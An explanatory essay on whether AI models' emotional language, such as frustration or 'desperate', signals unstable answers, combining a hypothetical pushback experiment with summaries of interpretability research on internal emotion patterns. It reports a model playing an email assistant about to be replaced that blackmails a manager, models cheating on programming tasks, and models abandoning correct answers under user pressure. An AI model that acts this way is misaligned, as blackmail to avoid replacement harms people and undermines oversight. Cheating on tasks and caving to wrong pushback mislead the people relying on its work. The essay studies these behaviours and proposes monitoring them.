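To find out whether expressed distress is a sign of unstable answers, a researcher has to record both in the same conversations. Suppose she holds 1,000 conversations about questions with known answers. In each one, the model first answers correctly and the user then wrongly rejects the answer. She scores the replies for frustration and notes whether the model abandons its answer:

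| | Hard questions | Easy questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High frustration | 30 of 100 changed (30%) | None | 30 of 100 changed (30%) |
| Low frustration | 60 of 200 changed (30%) | 30 of 700 changed (4%) | 90 of 900 changed (10%) |

Across all questions, the model changes its answers three times as often when it expresses high frustration. Among hard questions alone, it changes them equally often with or without high frustration. Hard questions produce both the frustration and the changes, so training the model to sound calmer wouldn't make its answers more stable. High frustration would also be a poor warning sign in this example, because it was absent for 90 of the 120 changed answers.

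Comparing runs of the same question would remove the effect of question difficulty. The researcher would also have to compare replies at the same turn, since both frustration and changed answers may become more common as rejections accumulate. If frustration on one turn still predicted a changed answer on the next, it would be a useful warning, whatever caused the frustration.

Comparing the two versions of Gemma is a more direct test. If frustration makes answers unstable, the retrained version should abandon fewer correct answers than the original. If both versions abandon equally many, the retraining changed the tone but not the instability. The benchmark scores that Soligo and colleagues report can't show which is the case, because total accuracy can stay level while individual answers change. A difference between the versions wouldn't be conclusive either, since the retraining may have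 altered more than the frustration.

### The case for emotional terms, and the case against

The best argument for keeping words such as "desperate" comes from research on what happens inside a model. For Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. The patterns also appeared outside stories. The larger the dose of a painkiller a user reported taking, the stronger the "afraid" pattern became and the weaker the "calm" pattern.

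The researchers then strengthened or weakened the patterns. In one test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found evidence of a manager's affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. The same changes had the same effects on how often the model cheated in programming tasks it couldn't complete honestly.

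Weakening "calm" increased cheating and led to outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical, so counting emotional words would have missed those cases. Anthropic argues that "desperate" therefore names a measurable pattern that affects behaviour, and that people who refuse to use such terms could overlook those effects. It suggests monitoring these patterns as an early warning.

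The company also accepts that emotional terms can encourage misplaced trust or attachment. They can mislead in technical work too. Weakening the "nervous" pattern made blackmail more common, so a developer trying to build a less nervous model might get a more dangerous one. The patterns mostly follow the content the model is currently processing, including the feelings of characters in a story, and don't record a lasting mood. A strong "afraid" pattern during a conversation about an overdose is therefore not a reason to call the model fearful.

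The words are also poor guides to what a model will do, because a "desperate" model may stop too soon or carry on far too long. In a coding session, the "desperate" pattern became active as Sonnet 4.5 ran low on tokens, and Cognition saw the same model finish too early in that situation. In another case, the pattern grew stronger as Mythos Preview tried 847 times to get round a fault in a tool that had stopped returning any output. The model described one of these attempts in a code comment as a "desperate hack".

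Anthropic defends using emotional terms for patterns that its researchers have measured, but a user sees only the text, which may not match those patterns. In one conversation with Mythos 5, a writer sent furious, profane messages about errors in a draft. The model's visible reasoning was sympathetic and treated the complaints as fair, yet Anthropic's internal probe for "feeling anxious" flagged the conversation. A user can learn more about such a model's reliability by counting its changed answers and unfinished tasks than by judging how anxious it sounds.

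Counting outputs can't show whether a model feels anything, and Anthropic states that its internal measurements can't either. Soligo and colleagues likewise say their results don't show whether Gemma's outbursts came from coherent internal states, role play or patterns learned from human writing. An absence of outbursts is no easier to interpret. Retraining almost eliminated Gemma's expressions of despair and also reduced internal signs of negative emotion, which makes it less likely that the model was merely hiding them. But the same changes could occur whether the model had stopped feeling distress or had never felt any.
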